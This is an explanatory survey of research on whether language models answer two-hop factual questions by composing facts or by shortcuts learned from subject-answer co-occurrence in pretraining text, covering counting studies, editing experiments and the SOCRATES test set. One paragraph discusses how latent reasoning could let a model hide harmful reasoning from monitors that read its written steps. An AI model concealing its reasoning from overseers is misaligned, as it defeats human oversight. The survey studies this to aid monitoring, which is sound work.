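# Subject-answer co-occurrence in pretraining text and shortcuts in two-hop factual answers

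## Two ways to answer a two-hop question

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a large language model. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it better predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The model learns facts as a by-product. If the text often mentions that the actress Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, the trained model will probably give the right year when asked. Researchers call this a single-hop fact, meaning that it links one entity to another through one relation.

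A two-hop question requires two single-hop facts, joined by an entity that the question does not name. Suppose a model must complete the sentence "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the Summer Olympics were hosted in" with the name of a country. She was born in 1984, the Games of 1984 took place in Los Angeles, and so the answer is the United States. The usual notation for the parts is:

- e1, the subject: Scarlett Johansson
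- r1, the first relation: year of birth
- e2, the bridge entity: 1984
- r2, the second relation: country that hosted the Summer Olympics of that year
- e3, the answer: the United States

The two single-hop facts are then r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, and the whole question amounts to r2(r1(e1)).

A model that is allowed to write before it answers can state the year and continue from there. These written intermediate steps are called chain of thought (CoT). When the model has to answer at once, whatever connects Johansson to the United States happens inside the network, where it is harder to see. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

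### Composition and shortcuts

One route to the answer is composition. The model works out internally that the year in question is 1984, and then uses 1984 to look up the host country. The order matters, because a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, spell out the difficulty with the question of who is married to the performer of the song "Imagine". If layer 20 supplies the fact that John Lennon performed it, and layer 10 holds the fact that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, the bridge entity turns up after the layer that could have used it. Chain of thought removes the problem, since a bridge entity that the model has written down goes back in at the bottom of the stack. (Bad ordering cannot be the whole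 story, though: when the same researchers forced newly taught facts into the right layers, composition still failed.)

The other route is a direct shortcut, a learned link from subject to answer that bypasses the bridge entity. Johansson is an American film star, and many documents that mention her also mention the United States. A model could learn that association and produce the right country without using 1984. Such a link would come from co-occurrence, the appearance of two entities in the same training sequence or, as a workable approximation, the same document.

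Shortcuts differ in how much of the question they use. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, describe a shortcut in which the model treats "host country of the Olympics in the birth year of" as a single relation and stores its value for a given subject like any other fact. A cruder shortcut ignores the relation. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, studied it for single-hop facts. In their example, a model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu because Chicago is the place that appears most often with his name.

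A relation-answer shortcut, by contrast, is a guess based on the wording of the relation, regardless of the subject. The United States has hosted more Summer Olympics than any other country, so a model that knows nothing about Johansson could do quite well by always giving that answer. The question about her is therefore a poor test, though it illustrates both kinds of shortcut well.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, separate the two kinds by deleting parts of the prompt. They make two shortened versions of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If a model produces Yoko Ono for "The spouse of the performer is", it did not need the song, and the relation-answer shortcut is the likely explanation. If it produces her for "The spouse of Imagine is", it did not need to know that the bridge is a performer, which points to a direct link from song to spouse. They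 discard any question that a model gets right in either form. The filter is sensible and easy to apply, but it probably misses some shortcuts. A model that had stored the phrase about the performer's spouse as a composite relation might fail on both shortened prompts and still answer the full one without identifying John Lennon. SOCRATES, a later set of test questions, uses the training text to rule out shortcuts instead.

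### Why a correct answer settles little

Both routes produce the same answer, so someone who sees only "the United States" can't tell which one the model took. As Balesni and colleagues point out, the ordinary training objective scores the predicted answer regardless of whether memorization or two-hop reasoning produced it. The objective therefore doesn't rule out the shortcut in cases where it gives the right answer.

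Measurements inside a model support this. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) decoded the intermediate states of Llama 3 (3B), a small open model, on a range of two-step tasks that it answered correctly. When the model had to give the antonym of an English word in Spanish, the English antonym showed up clearly in those states. When it had to go from a film to its director's year of birth, they found no decodable trace of the director. Across tasks, accuracy and the strength of the trace were only weakly related (r² = 0.22), so high accuracy is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. A missing trace doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut, since the intermediate answer could be present in a form that the decoding tool misses.

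A single answer may also come from more than one route. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) think it unlikely that a single deterministic algorithm governs a large model's predictions. They expect the output to combine several pathways, from shallow matching of words that occur together to real multi-hop reasoning.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found what looks like such a mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their reconstruction of the computation contained an intermediate step for Texas. When they suppressed the internal features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so its answer depended on the bridge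 entity. They nevertheless conclude that the two-step path coexists with shortcut reasoning. This evidence comes from one prompt in a collection of deliberately chosen success cases, so it shows that the mixture can occur but not how common it is.

If pathways add up in this way, it is often better to ask how much composition and the shortcut each contribute, and whether composition would have sufficed alone, than to ask which one the model used.

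### The compositionality gap

Research on two-hop answers started from failures. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family of models on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic matters, and found that the models often knew both single-hop facts and still got the two-hop question wrong. They named this the compositionality gap. As a fraction:

compositionality gap = (both single-hop facts right, two-hop question wrong) ÷ (both single-hop facts right)

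If a model knows both facts behind each of 100 two-hop questions and answers 60 of them correctly, the compositionality gap is 40%. The other 60% corresponds to what later work calls latent composability, but only if the model wrote no intermediate steps and the researchers first excluded questions it could answer through shortcuts.

Newer models have the gap too. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 39% for the largest (405 billion). The gap shrank more slowly as models grew, and did not shrink at all between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. These percentages pool four tasks, and only two concern encyclopedic facts (the others are antonym translation and arithmetic), so they do not measure factual composition alone.

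*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) has a smaller but more informative example. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered every single-hop question behind 20 two-hop chains, but completed only 12 of the chains in one phrasing and 14 in another. A typical error among the three models tested was to give the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. Twenty chains is a very small sample, but a model that answers "Denmark" has presumably completed the first hop and failed at the second.

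*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes the gap as persistent, but it is not a fixed limit. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* used questions designed to make memorized answers unlikely. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%.

The gap is poorly suited to detecting shortcuts because it counts only wrong answers. When a model has memorized the correct answer to a two-hop question, that answer makes the gap smaller. A model that had memorized very many subject-answer links but could not compose facts would therefore appear to compose fairly well.

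### Why the route matters

A shortcut is harmless for someone who only wants to know where the 1984 Olympics were, but it can produce a wrong answer when a fact changes. Model editing changes a single fact inside a trained model without training it again. Ju and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that the next Olympic Games will be in Japan, and an editor who changes the host country to France. Asked on which continent the Games will take place, a model that composes the two facts should now answer Europe, while one with a direct link from the Games to Asia will still answer Asia. Yang and colleagues conclude more generally that if a model recalls complex facts instead of inferring them, editing the base facts will never be enough. Because an edit is one of the few situations in which the two routes give different answers, it can also be used to test which route a model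 takes.

Stronger internal composition could make models more efficient in two ways. Yang and colleagues hope it would let models use their parameters better, because a model that composes need not store the same information redundantly. It can use one fact about the 1984 Olympics for everyone born that year, whereas shortcuts need a separate link for each person. Composing internally could also save the time and computation a model uses to generate a chain of thought token by token before it reaches the answer.

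The same ability is less welcome to people who want to supervise AI systems by reading what they write. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions for this reason. If models could not combine even two known facts without writing down the bridge, they would probably also have to write out the much longer reasoning behind a seriously harmful action, and a monitor could catch it. Shortcuts make this harder to judge, because a model that answers from memory may appear to have hidden reasoning abilities that it lacks. The researchers are cautious about generalizing from trivia to dangerous behavior, and suggest that it might be best to test monitoring directly, on models that carry out realistic tasks.

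### Three claims to keep apart

It is easy to slide from "models often use co-occurrence" to "models cannot compose". Between these lie three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that *co-occurrence predicts success*, meaning that models answer a two-hop question correctly more often when its subject and answer appear together in the training text. Counting can establish this, but the claim could be true even if no model had ever used a shortcut. Famous people appear in more documents with everything, including their year of birth, so a model learns the single-hop facts about them better and may compose those facts more easily.

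A stronger claim is that *co-occurrence causes the shortcut*, meaning that the model would lack the direct link if it had not seen subject and answer together. The direct test is to change the text, retrain the model and compare its answers, but this is hardly affordable for large models. Elazar and colleagues instead used a causal graph, which states their assumptions about what influences what, to estimate the effect from existing data. They found significant effects of subject-object co-occurrence for the 32 pretrained models they considered. This is decent evidence that the mechanism exists, but it concerns single-hop facts and depends on the graph's assumptions being correct.

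The strongest claim is that models do not compose two facts at all unless the subject and answer co-occur in the training text. If so, accuracy should drop to the level of guessing on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together. One clean counterexample would refute this. The Dallas case does not qualify, because Dallas and Austin must appear together in a vast number of documents. Balesni and colleagues provide a better candidate. They trained models on invented facts, such as that a person named Kevin's favorite programming language is Python. The models could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language, although no text had linked that creator to the invented Kevin. When both facts were invented and learned from separate documents, models given the same kind of training performed at chance.

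In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found in controlled experiments that composition carried over to new questions only for individuals who had appeared in compositional contexts during pretraining. This held however well the model had learned the separate facts about other individuals. The result suggests that composition depends on whether the training text had used a person in a two-step statement, which is a different condition from whether that person's name had appeared beside the answer.

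## Counting subject-answer pairs in training text

The weakest claim is that co-occurrence predicts success. It looks easy to check by counting how often each subject appears with its answer in the training text, then testing whether the model does better when the count is high. Most studies of this kind concern single-hop facts, but they are relevant here because a direct shortcut in effect turns a two-hop question into a single-hop one.

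### Single-hop facts

Elazar and colleagues estimated how much BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank in a sentence, are influenced by the candidate answer that appears most often with a subject. They counted the sentences containing both in the Wikipedia and book text used to train those models. The web browser Safari, for instance, appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. For each subject, they compared the most frequent candidate with the second most frequent, which holds the subject's fame constant. They also wrote prompts for which the most frequent candidate is probably wrong. One model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

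To keep the size of the count from distorting the comparison, they sorted the pairs into five bins by count, compared companions within each bin, and averaged over the bins:

effect = Σ P(bin) × [P(model gives the word | top companion, bin) − P(model gives the word | not top companion, bin)]

The effect was 18.54 percentage points for BERT-base, 5.83 for a RoBERTa model that they trained on the same text, and less than half a point for networks with random weights. It also varied widely between relations. The average over 25 separately trained copies of BERT was 57.73 points for a product's manufacturer but only 1.93 for a person's place of birth, the relation in the Obama and Chicago example. Elazar and colleagues assume that their causal graph leaves out no common influence on counts and answers, an assumption they call "strong and untestable".

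Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked more closely at wrong answers. They tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and three smaller GPT-Neo models, using document counts from the Pile, the models' pretraining corpus. When asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J answered Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, instead of Nokia, which appears with it in 1,744. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer had a higher count than the right one. This share rises from 0% where the right answer appears in nearly every document about the subject to 95% where it almost never does. Much of the rise is arithmetic, because if the right answer has never appeared with the subject, nearly any wrong answer will have a higher count.

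A baseline that uses no language model gets about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J does. It chooses, from the possible answers for a relation, the word that appears most often with the subject. Good single-hop accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the relation. Further training on the facts raised accuracy, but it still depended on co-occurrence counts. When Kang and Choi left the highest-count facts out of that training, GPT-J learned more of the rare facts in the training set but did no better on new ones.

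Counts also correlate with how a model represents a relation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined when a linear map can approximate the model's computation of the answer from the subject. For "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the model's internal vector for Miles Davis and o the vector from which it produces "trumpet". The relation is linear to the extent that one matrix W and one vector b give o ≈ Ws + b for every musician. They scored each map by using it to alter s so that the model would name another musician's instrument, then measuring how often it did.

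The score rose with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects shared a training sequence (r = 0.82). It correlated less with the frequency of the subjects (r = 0.66) or of the objects (r = 0.59). This is some evidence that the pair count measures more than fame, since fame should also raise the subject's own count. But the correlation uses averages over whole relations, and having a linear map is different from answering correctly. OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public, named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples, although stars and their constellations shared only about 21 sequences on average.

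### Counts for multi-hop questions

Ju and colleagues extended the counting to questions with several hops. They took 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, a test set that Zexuan Zhong and colleagues built from the Wikidata database for research on model editing. The questions are split equally among two, three and four hops. For each question, Ju and colleagues counted how often the subject and the final answer appeared together in English Wikipedia and in a sample of about 10 billion tokens from Dolma, a public collection of training text.

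More than two thirds of the pairs co-occurred at least once, and some co-occurred over 10,000 times. The counts from the two corpora correlated at r = 0.74, which Ju and colleagues take as a reason to use Wikipedia as a proxy corpus. This correlation does not measure how the counts relate to a model's answers.

The individual counts need some caution. Twitter and the United States of America have a plausible count of 35,435 in Wikipedia. Fanta and Atlanta, where the soft drink's maker has its headquarters, have 25,834, which is hard to believe. The count may be so high because the search matched bare letters, which would also find "fantasy" and "fantastic". Rhode Island and English have the highest count among the published examples (42,754), but "English" is a common word in Wikipedia articles on any subject.

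Ju and colleagues do not report how the model's accuracy varies with these counts, so their study does not directly test whether co-occurrence predicts success. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), which also found Ofir Press's celebrity questions prone to shortcuts, summarizes their finding as a correlation between counts and shortcuts. That summary is fair if "shortcuts" means the two indirect signs Ju and colleagues measured, one in the model's neurons and one in its answers after an edit.

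### Neuron overlap

If a model composes facts, it should use many of the same neurons for the whole question as for its parts. Ju and colleagues tested this on GPT-J. They scaled each neuron in the feed-forward layers from zero up to its actual value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded. Neurons with a total above 0.2 counted as crucial. They then computed

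overlap = (crucial neurons shared by the multi-hop question and its single-hop questions) ÷ (crucial neurons of the single-hop questions)

and took a low overlap as a sign of a shortcut. They used two kinds of prompt. A few-shot prompt shows the model solved examples with nothing but the final answers, while the CoT prompt shows the same examples with written reasoning.

| Prompt | Subject-answer count of 10 or less | Count above 10 |
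|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 3.41% | 2.89% |
| CoT | 3.61% | 3.46% |

As expected, overlap is lower for pairs with high counts, and lower when the model has to answer at once. But the differences are about half a percentage point or less, and overlap is only about 3% in every case. Even when GPT-J writes out its reasoning, nearly all the neurons that matter for the single-hop questions do not reappear. Ju and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of single-hop questions and partly to neurons that respond to wording and syntax. Those influences are evidently much larger than the one they were looking for. With a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the advantage of CoT for low-count pairs disappears (3.01% against 3.09%).

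The comparison between prompts also has a problem. When a model answers after a chain of thought, the bridge entity is already in the text, so the last step is a single-hop question. We would expect more overlap with chain-of-thought prompts than with few-shot prompts, even if the few-shot answers involved no shortcuts.

### Edits that leave the old answer in place

The editing results are more substantial. One MQuAKE question is what country Twitter's CEO is a citizen of, with Jack Dorsey as the bridge entity. The edit changes Dorsey's citizenship in the model from the United States to Latvia. Ju and colleagues call it a shortcut failure when the edited model gives Dorsey as Twitter's CEO and Latvia as his country of citizenship, but still answers the full question with "United States".

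They edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) with MEND, ROME and MEMIT, and asked each multi-hop question in three phrasings. Between 14.6% and 24.1% of the edited items produced at least one shortcut failure. The abstract gives a figure of about 20% of the failures, but the published percentages are of all edited items. Items with shortcut failures on all three phrasings had the highest average co-occurrence counts, although a few pairs with counts in the tens of thousands can dominate such an average.

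Ju and colleagues then tried a remedy on the items with counts above 10. They found the neurons crucial to all three phrasings of the multi-hop question and set them to zero. The table gives the percentage of items where at least one of the three phrasings succeeded, and the percentage where at least one led to a shortcut failure.

| Model and method | Success, all items | Success, count above 10 | Success after erasing | Shortcut failure, all items | Shortcut failure, count above 10 | Shortcut failure after erasing |
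|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 23.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 19.0 | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 8.9 | 13.7 | 15.8 | 14.6 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 9.0 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 19.2 | 25.9 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 20.0 | 25.0 | 23.8 | 21.0 | 31.1 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 12.2 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 12.6 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 21.6 | 29.3 | 22.1 |

Shortcut failures are more common among high-count items, as the shortcut account predicts, but so are successes, in all six rows. If a high count mainly meant that a stored link was blocking the new answer, successes should be less common. Ju and colleagues conclude that items with shortcuts are both easier to edit and riskier. Another possible explanation is that high-count items concern better-known entities, so the edited model more often answers all the single-hop questions correctly. Only items that pass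 this test can count as shortcut failures, and they are presumably also the most likely to succeed. Better knowledge would then raise both percentages even if shortcuts played no role. The number of hops could also matter, since the results pool questions with two, three and four hops.

Erasing the neurons reduced shortcut failures in every row, by up to 10 points, but successes rose by less than 3 points and fell in one row. So the model often stopped giving the old answer without starting to give the new one. Erasure is a weak test of the mechanism, because zeroing neurons that support "United States" should make that answer less likely however the model reached it. Ju and colleagues regard the method as a mitigation and think a real solution would have to change pretraining.

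A model can also keep giving the old answer after an edit without any direct link between the subject and that answer. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a model looks up facts about a named subject in its early layers and facts about an unnamed bridge entity in later ones. The usual editing methods change only the early layers. In the Twitter example, the model would correctly get from Twitter to Dorsey and then retrieve the old fact about Dorsey's citizenship from a later layer, so its outdated answer would come from composing two facts.

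This account and the shortcut account predict different results. A direct link from subject to answer bypasses both facts, so if the model relies on one, an edit to the first hop should fail as often as an edit to the second. Zhang and colleagues edited GPT-J with another method, PMET, and asked two-hop questions. The model gave the right new answer 64.29% of the time when the edit concerned the first hop, and 2.93% of the time when it concerned the second. Direct links can hardly be the main cause of failure on these questions. The contrast is weaker on the full set of 3,000 MQuAKE items, where the model kept the old answer in 23.6% of cases with an edit at the start of the chain and 41.9% of those with an edit at the end. Direct links may therefore cause some of the failures, but we can't treat Ju and colleagues' failure rate as a rate of shortcuts.

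### The popularity confound

If two-hop accuracy correlated strongly with subject-answer counts, fame could still explain the correlation, since famous people have higher counts with almost any answer and models learn more facts about them.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) found that models struggle with less popular facts, and that making them larger mainly helps with the popular ones. A model that always composed the two facts, with no direct link between subject and answer, would therefore still do better on questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text.

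Fame probably also makes training text more likely to state the two-hop fact outright, because people write more about the famous. For example, a news article might mention "Twitter's American chief executive".

 

A sentence that states the fact adds to the count and also teaches the model the answer directly, which gives it a shortcut. A document that contains both names without stating the fact adds just as much, so the count doesn't distinguish the two cases. The difference may matter, because Karmim and colleagues found that composition depended on whether a person had appeared in compositional contexts during pretraining.

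Ju and colleagues' published examples illustrate the confound. The high-count subjects are Twitter, Rhode Island and Fanta. The zero-count subjects include Jerry Rivers and Nick Rimando, whom far fewer people write about. The zero-count questions are also stranger. One asks for the capital of the country in which the sport of Nick Rimando's position originated, and a model could fail at that for many reasons besides the lack of a direct link between Rimando and London.

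### A worked example with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented. A researcher asks a model 2,000 two-hop questions, half with a high subject-answer count and half with a low one. The researcher also asks the single-hop questions that each one combines.

| Correct two-hop answers (invented) | High count | Low count |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows both hops | 400 of 800 (50%) | 135 of 300 (45%) |
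| Model misses at least one hop | 10 of 200 (5%) | 35 of 700 (5%) |
| All questions | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |

Most of the raw gap of 24 percentage points arises not from shortcuts but because the model knows both hops for 80% of the high-count questions and only 30% of the low-count ones. The gap is 5 points among questions whose two hops the model knows and zero among the rest. The formula that Elazar and colleagues used for their bins also applies here. The model knows both hops for 1,100 of the 2,000 questions, or 55%, so the adjusted effect is 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 0 = 2.75 points.

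Even the 5 points might not come from shortcuts. "Knows both hops" is a yes-or-no label for something that comes in degrees, and a model may retrieve a celebrity's birth year more reliably than an obscure person's even if it gets both right when asked directly. An analysis like this one would also need to check both hops for every question. Biran and colleagues sorted their questions by which hops the model knew, but they checked only the first hop for questions it answered correctly, which was enough for their purpose.

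The second row usually gets too little attention. A model that lacks one of the two facts can't compose them, so its correct answers in this row must come from guessing or a shortcut. If the model had answered 60 of the 200 high-count questions in this row correctly (30%), against the same 5% for low counts, that would be much better evidence of direct links than the raw gap of 24 points. A researcher who discarded all questions with an unknown hop would miss this evidence.

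### What a causal test would vary

Retraining large models on altered text may be impractical, but Elazar and colleagues cite earlier work on subject-verb agreement in which researchers retrained several models with controlled word frequencies.

For two-hop questions, the experimenter would have to vary how often the subject and answer appear together while holding constant how often each appears and how often the text states each single-hop fact. Randomly assigning subjects to high or low co-occurrence counts would break the link between co-occurrence and fame. The experimenter would also need to vary separately whether the shared documents state the two-hop fact or only contain both names. Zhang, Li and Wu give a reason to expect different effects in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, where they argue that models finetuned on a small amount of text tend to learn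 which words occur together instead of the facts the text states, and that models encode the two kinds of knowledge differently.

This gives a baseline in which the subject and answer never appear in the same document, plus four versions of the training text with few or many shared documents, with or without a statement of the two-hop fact. If co-occurrence alone is enough to create a direct link between subject and answer, accuracy should rise with the number of shared documents even when none of them states the fact, and it should rise most for questions where the model lacks one of the hops. Editing the first hop would provide a further check, since the model should still give the old answer more often for subjects with many shared documents.

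## Building test questions whose subject and answer never appear together

Researchers can rule out co-occurrence by asking a model only questions whose subject and answer never appear in the same training document. This costs less than retraining a model on altered text. If the model still answers correctly without writing any steps, its answer can't come from having seen the pair together. The method works even on commercial models, but it requires at least a rough idea of what was in their training text.

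### How existing questions fare

Compositional Celebrities, the question set that Ofir Press and colleagues published with their work on the compositionality gap, is an obvious place to start because others have since used it to study two-hop reasoning. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), for example, used 6,547 of its questions to investigate what happens inside a model between the two hops. Each question concerned an attribute of a celebrity's birthplace. For instance, a question might ask for the capital of the country where a singer was born. The set included 14 types of question, with 117 countries as bridge entities.

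Sohee Yang, Nora Kassner and colleagues audited the whole set in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. They searched version 1.5 of Dolma, the public text collection that Ju and colleagues had sampled, for documents that contain both the subject and the answer of a question. They found at least one such document for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%). The share ranged from 20.5% to 100% depending on the category, so in the worst case a whole category is unusable. That leaves 1,278 questions. (The paper prints a total of 1,728, which is a slip, since the rows of its table sum to 1,278.)

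The 85.3% are questions for which a shortcut is possible, but many of them may not involve one. A question fails the audit if its subject and answer appear together in even one document, and a model is unlikely to learn much from one document. Some matches will also be accidental, as in Ju and colleagues' counts, but searching more text could only raise the figure. The audit shows that a high score on the full set is poor evidence of composition.

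### Constructing SOCRATES

The same researchers built a new question set, SOCRATES (from "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), which they first described in 2024 and published in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2025. One question asks for the national anthem of the country that is home to the Royal University of Law and Economics. The university (e1) is in Cambodia (e2), whose anthem is "Nokor Reach" (e3).

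The researchers took their facts from Wikidata and chose relations whose subjects and answers were unlikely to appear together, which avoided much of the co-occurrence before any corpus search. Articles about a law school, for example, rarely have a reason to name an anthem. The question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics would be unusable as a test item because its subject and answer are likely to appear together.

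They also set exclusions for particular relations, because different relations cause different problems. For instance, up to three people can share a Nobel Prize in physics, so a question about a given year's winner may have several correct answers, while a question about a country's national anthem rarely does.

The test set also excludes questions whose bridge entity a model could guess from the subject's name. The University of Cambodia would make a bad subject because a model could guess its country without knowing anything about the university, leaving only the second hop, from Cambodia to its anthem. The Royal University of Law and Economics passes, although "Royal" faintly hints that the country is a monarchy.

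Fixed templates turn the facts into questions. Each item consists of a two-hop question and the two single-hop questions behind it, in this example which country the university is in and what the anthem of Cambodia is. Items of the same type share templates, so differences in phrasing do not affect comparisons between them.

The developers of most large models do not disclose their pretraining text, so the researchers searched a proxy corpus of about 4.8 billion public documents. They dropped an item if any name of the subject appeared in the same document as any name of the answer. They included aliases because an anthem, for example, might appear under its original title in one document and in English translation in another. No document in the proxy corpus mentioned both the Royal University of Law and Economics and "Nokor Reach".

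Filtering reduced the set from about 100,000 cases to 32,000 and finally to 7,232, roughly 7% of the original number.

False matches do much less harm here than in the counting studies, where an error like the implausible count for Fanta and Atlanta directly affected the result. In a filter, a false match removes one usable question, and with 100,000 candidates the researchers could lose a great many and still have enough. Missing a document that contains the pair is worse, because the question then stays in the set. It therefore makes sense to match generously and to exclude a question if even one document matches.

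### Checks on each model

A corpus search does not remove relation-answer shortcuts, where a model can guess the answer from the relation alone. For example, a two-hop question can ask who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year the Norwegian actress Turid Balke was born. She was born in 1921, and Albert Einstein won the prize for that year. There may well be no document that mentions both Balke and Einstein, but the question is still worthless for many models because Einstein is the first name they produce for any question about the physics prize. The researchers reject it as guessable.

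To find such cases, they adopted ablated prompts (prompts with a part deleted) from Biran and colleagues. With the subject deleted, the prompt becomes a request for the winner of the physics prize in an unspecified person's year of birth. If the model still produces Einstein, the question doesn't count for that model. The Cambodian item is much safer, because a model is very unlikely to produce "Nokor Reach" when it has to name the anthem of an unspecified university's country.

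SOCRATES uses the corpus search in place of Biran and colleagues' other prompt ("The spouse of Imagine is"). Filtering with that prompt could also remove cases of genuine composition, because a model might interpret the broken phrase by inferring that "Imagine" must refer to John Lennon and then retrieving his wife.

The results of Biran and colleagues also show how lenient ablated prompts are when used alone. Of 82,020 two-hop questions, between 70,334 and 74,056 survived, depending on which of six models they tested, so the filter removed at most 14%. This isn't directly comparable with the 85.3% in the audit of Compositional Celebrities, since the questions differ, but one reason to expect a large difference is that an ablated prompt removes a question only if the model answers the shortened version correctly, while the corpus search removes a pair whether or not any model has learned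 it. If a model knows almost nothing, almost every question survives the ablated prompts. More questions survived with the two older Pythia models than with any of the four Llama models.

Finally, the researchers remove answers in which the model writes out the intermediate step. The test asks for an immediate answer, but a model may reply that the university is in Cambodia and that the anthem is therefore "Nokor Reach", which amounts to a short chain of thought.

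What is left goes into the measure they call latent composability:

latent composability = (both single-hop facts right, two-hop question right) ÷ (both single-hop facts right)

Both counts include only questions that remained after the exclusions. The questions are restricted to facts the model knows so that a model that never learned where the university is doesn't lose points for failing to combine two facts.

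Suppose a model knows both facts behind 400 questions and answers 190 of them correctly (47.5%). Of those 190, it also gets 40 right on an ablated prompt, and in another 10 it names the bridge entity before the answer. Excluding these 50 from both counts leaves 140 correct answers to 350 questions, so its latent composability is 40%.

The exclusions can be wrong. A model that guesses Einstein on the ablated prompt might also be able to work out the answer from Balke's year of birth, and the measure doesn't count that ability. A more awkward problem is that each model ends up with its own set of questions. A model that has learned more obscure facts is tested on questions that a smaller model is not, and these may well be harder to compose. When two models have similar scores, it would be worth comparing them again on only the questions that count for both.

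### Other rules for excluding shortcuts

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 deal with the same problem, mostly by means other than a search of pretraining text.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) takes the most similar approach. It trains models on facts from a knowledge graph, so it needs no proxy corpus. In 528 of 6,133 two-hop validation questions (8.6%) and 5,666 of 64,811 in a larger set (8.7%), the subject and answer also appear together in a single-hop training fact, under any relation. Pairs that appear together in the two-hop training facts account for less than 5%. The paper keeps these questions and treats their share as a baseline for the accuracy that direct connections alone could provide. This baseline overstates what the shortcut could achieve, because a subject usually appears with several other entities in the training facts, and a model that knew only those pairings would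 still have to pick the right entity.

This kind of baseline keeps all the data and still allows a usable conclusion, since a model that scores far above 8.6% must be doing something else on most questions. But it only works if co-occurrence is rare. The corresponding baseline for Compositional Celebrities would be 85.3%, which hardly any score could exceed by a convincing margin.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, look for shortcuts in Wikidata, the database from which they build their questions. Each question is a chain of one to six facts, using 30 relations that have a single value, such as a film's director or a person's year of birth. They drop any chain in which two entities that aren't neighbors are directly linked in the database. They also drop chains in which an entity appears in the name of an earlier one, much like the name check in SOCRATES. They keep 200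 chains of each length and test a model only on chains for which it can recall each individual fact.

The rule about direct links would catch the Johansson question, because Wikidata lists the United States as her country of citizenship, but it is much weaker than a corpus search. Detkov and colleagues illustrate their two-hop questions with the year the director of *Jaws* was born. Wikidata is unlikely to link *Jaws* directly to 1946, but a great many documents about the film must contain that year, if only because they give Steven Spielberg's birth year. The question set draws on popular entities, which makes such cases more likely. Detkov and colleagues describe no search of training text, so a model that answers correctly from memory in their test could still be relying on co-occurrence.

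They also have a condition that removes the shortcut very thoroughly. It states the facts in the prompt and gives every entity an invented name, so the model can't use anything it remembers about the real entities. The prompt also includes sixteen other chains with the same relations, so the model has to follow the right chain from its start instead of picking out the only plausible answer. However, this condition tests how models combine facts they have been given, rather than facts they learned in training.

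*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) extends Biran and colleagues' shortened prompts to five languages. It selects questions separately for each model and language, keeping those where the model answers both single-hop questions correctly and fails on both shortened prompts. The correct answer must also be the same Wikidata entity in all five languages. Unlike an English text search, this method can expose a shortcut that the model has learned in one language but not in another. It still has the weaknesses of the shortened prompts.

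None of these rules replaces the corpus search in SOCRATES. A missing link in a database or a failure on a shortened prompt is only indirect evidence that the subject and answer never appeared together in a model's pretraining text.

### What a corpus search can miss

A search of 4.8 billion documents is still indirect evidence, because no commercial model was trained on exactly those documents. Licensed books, private archives and recent web pages may contain pairs that the proxy corpus lacks. The researchers also checked with Google Search, which covers pages outside that corpus.

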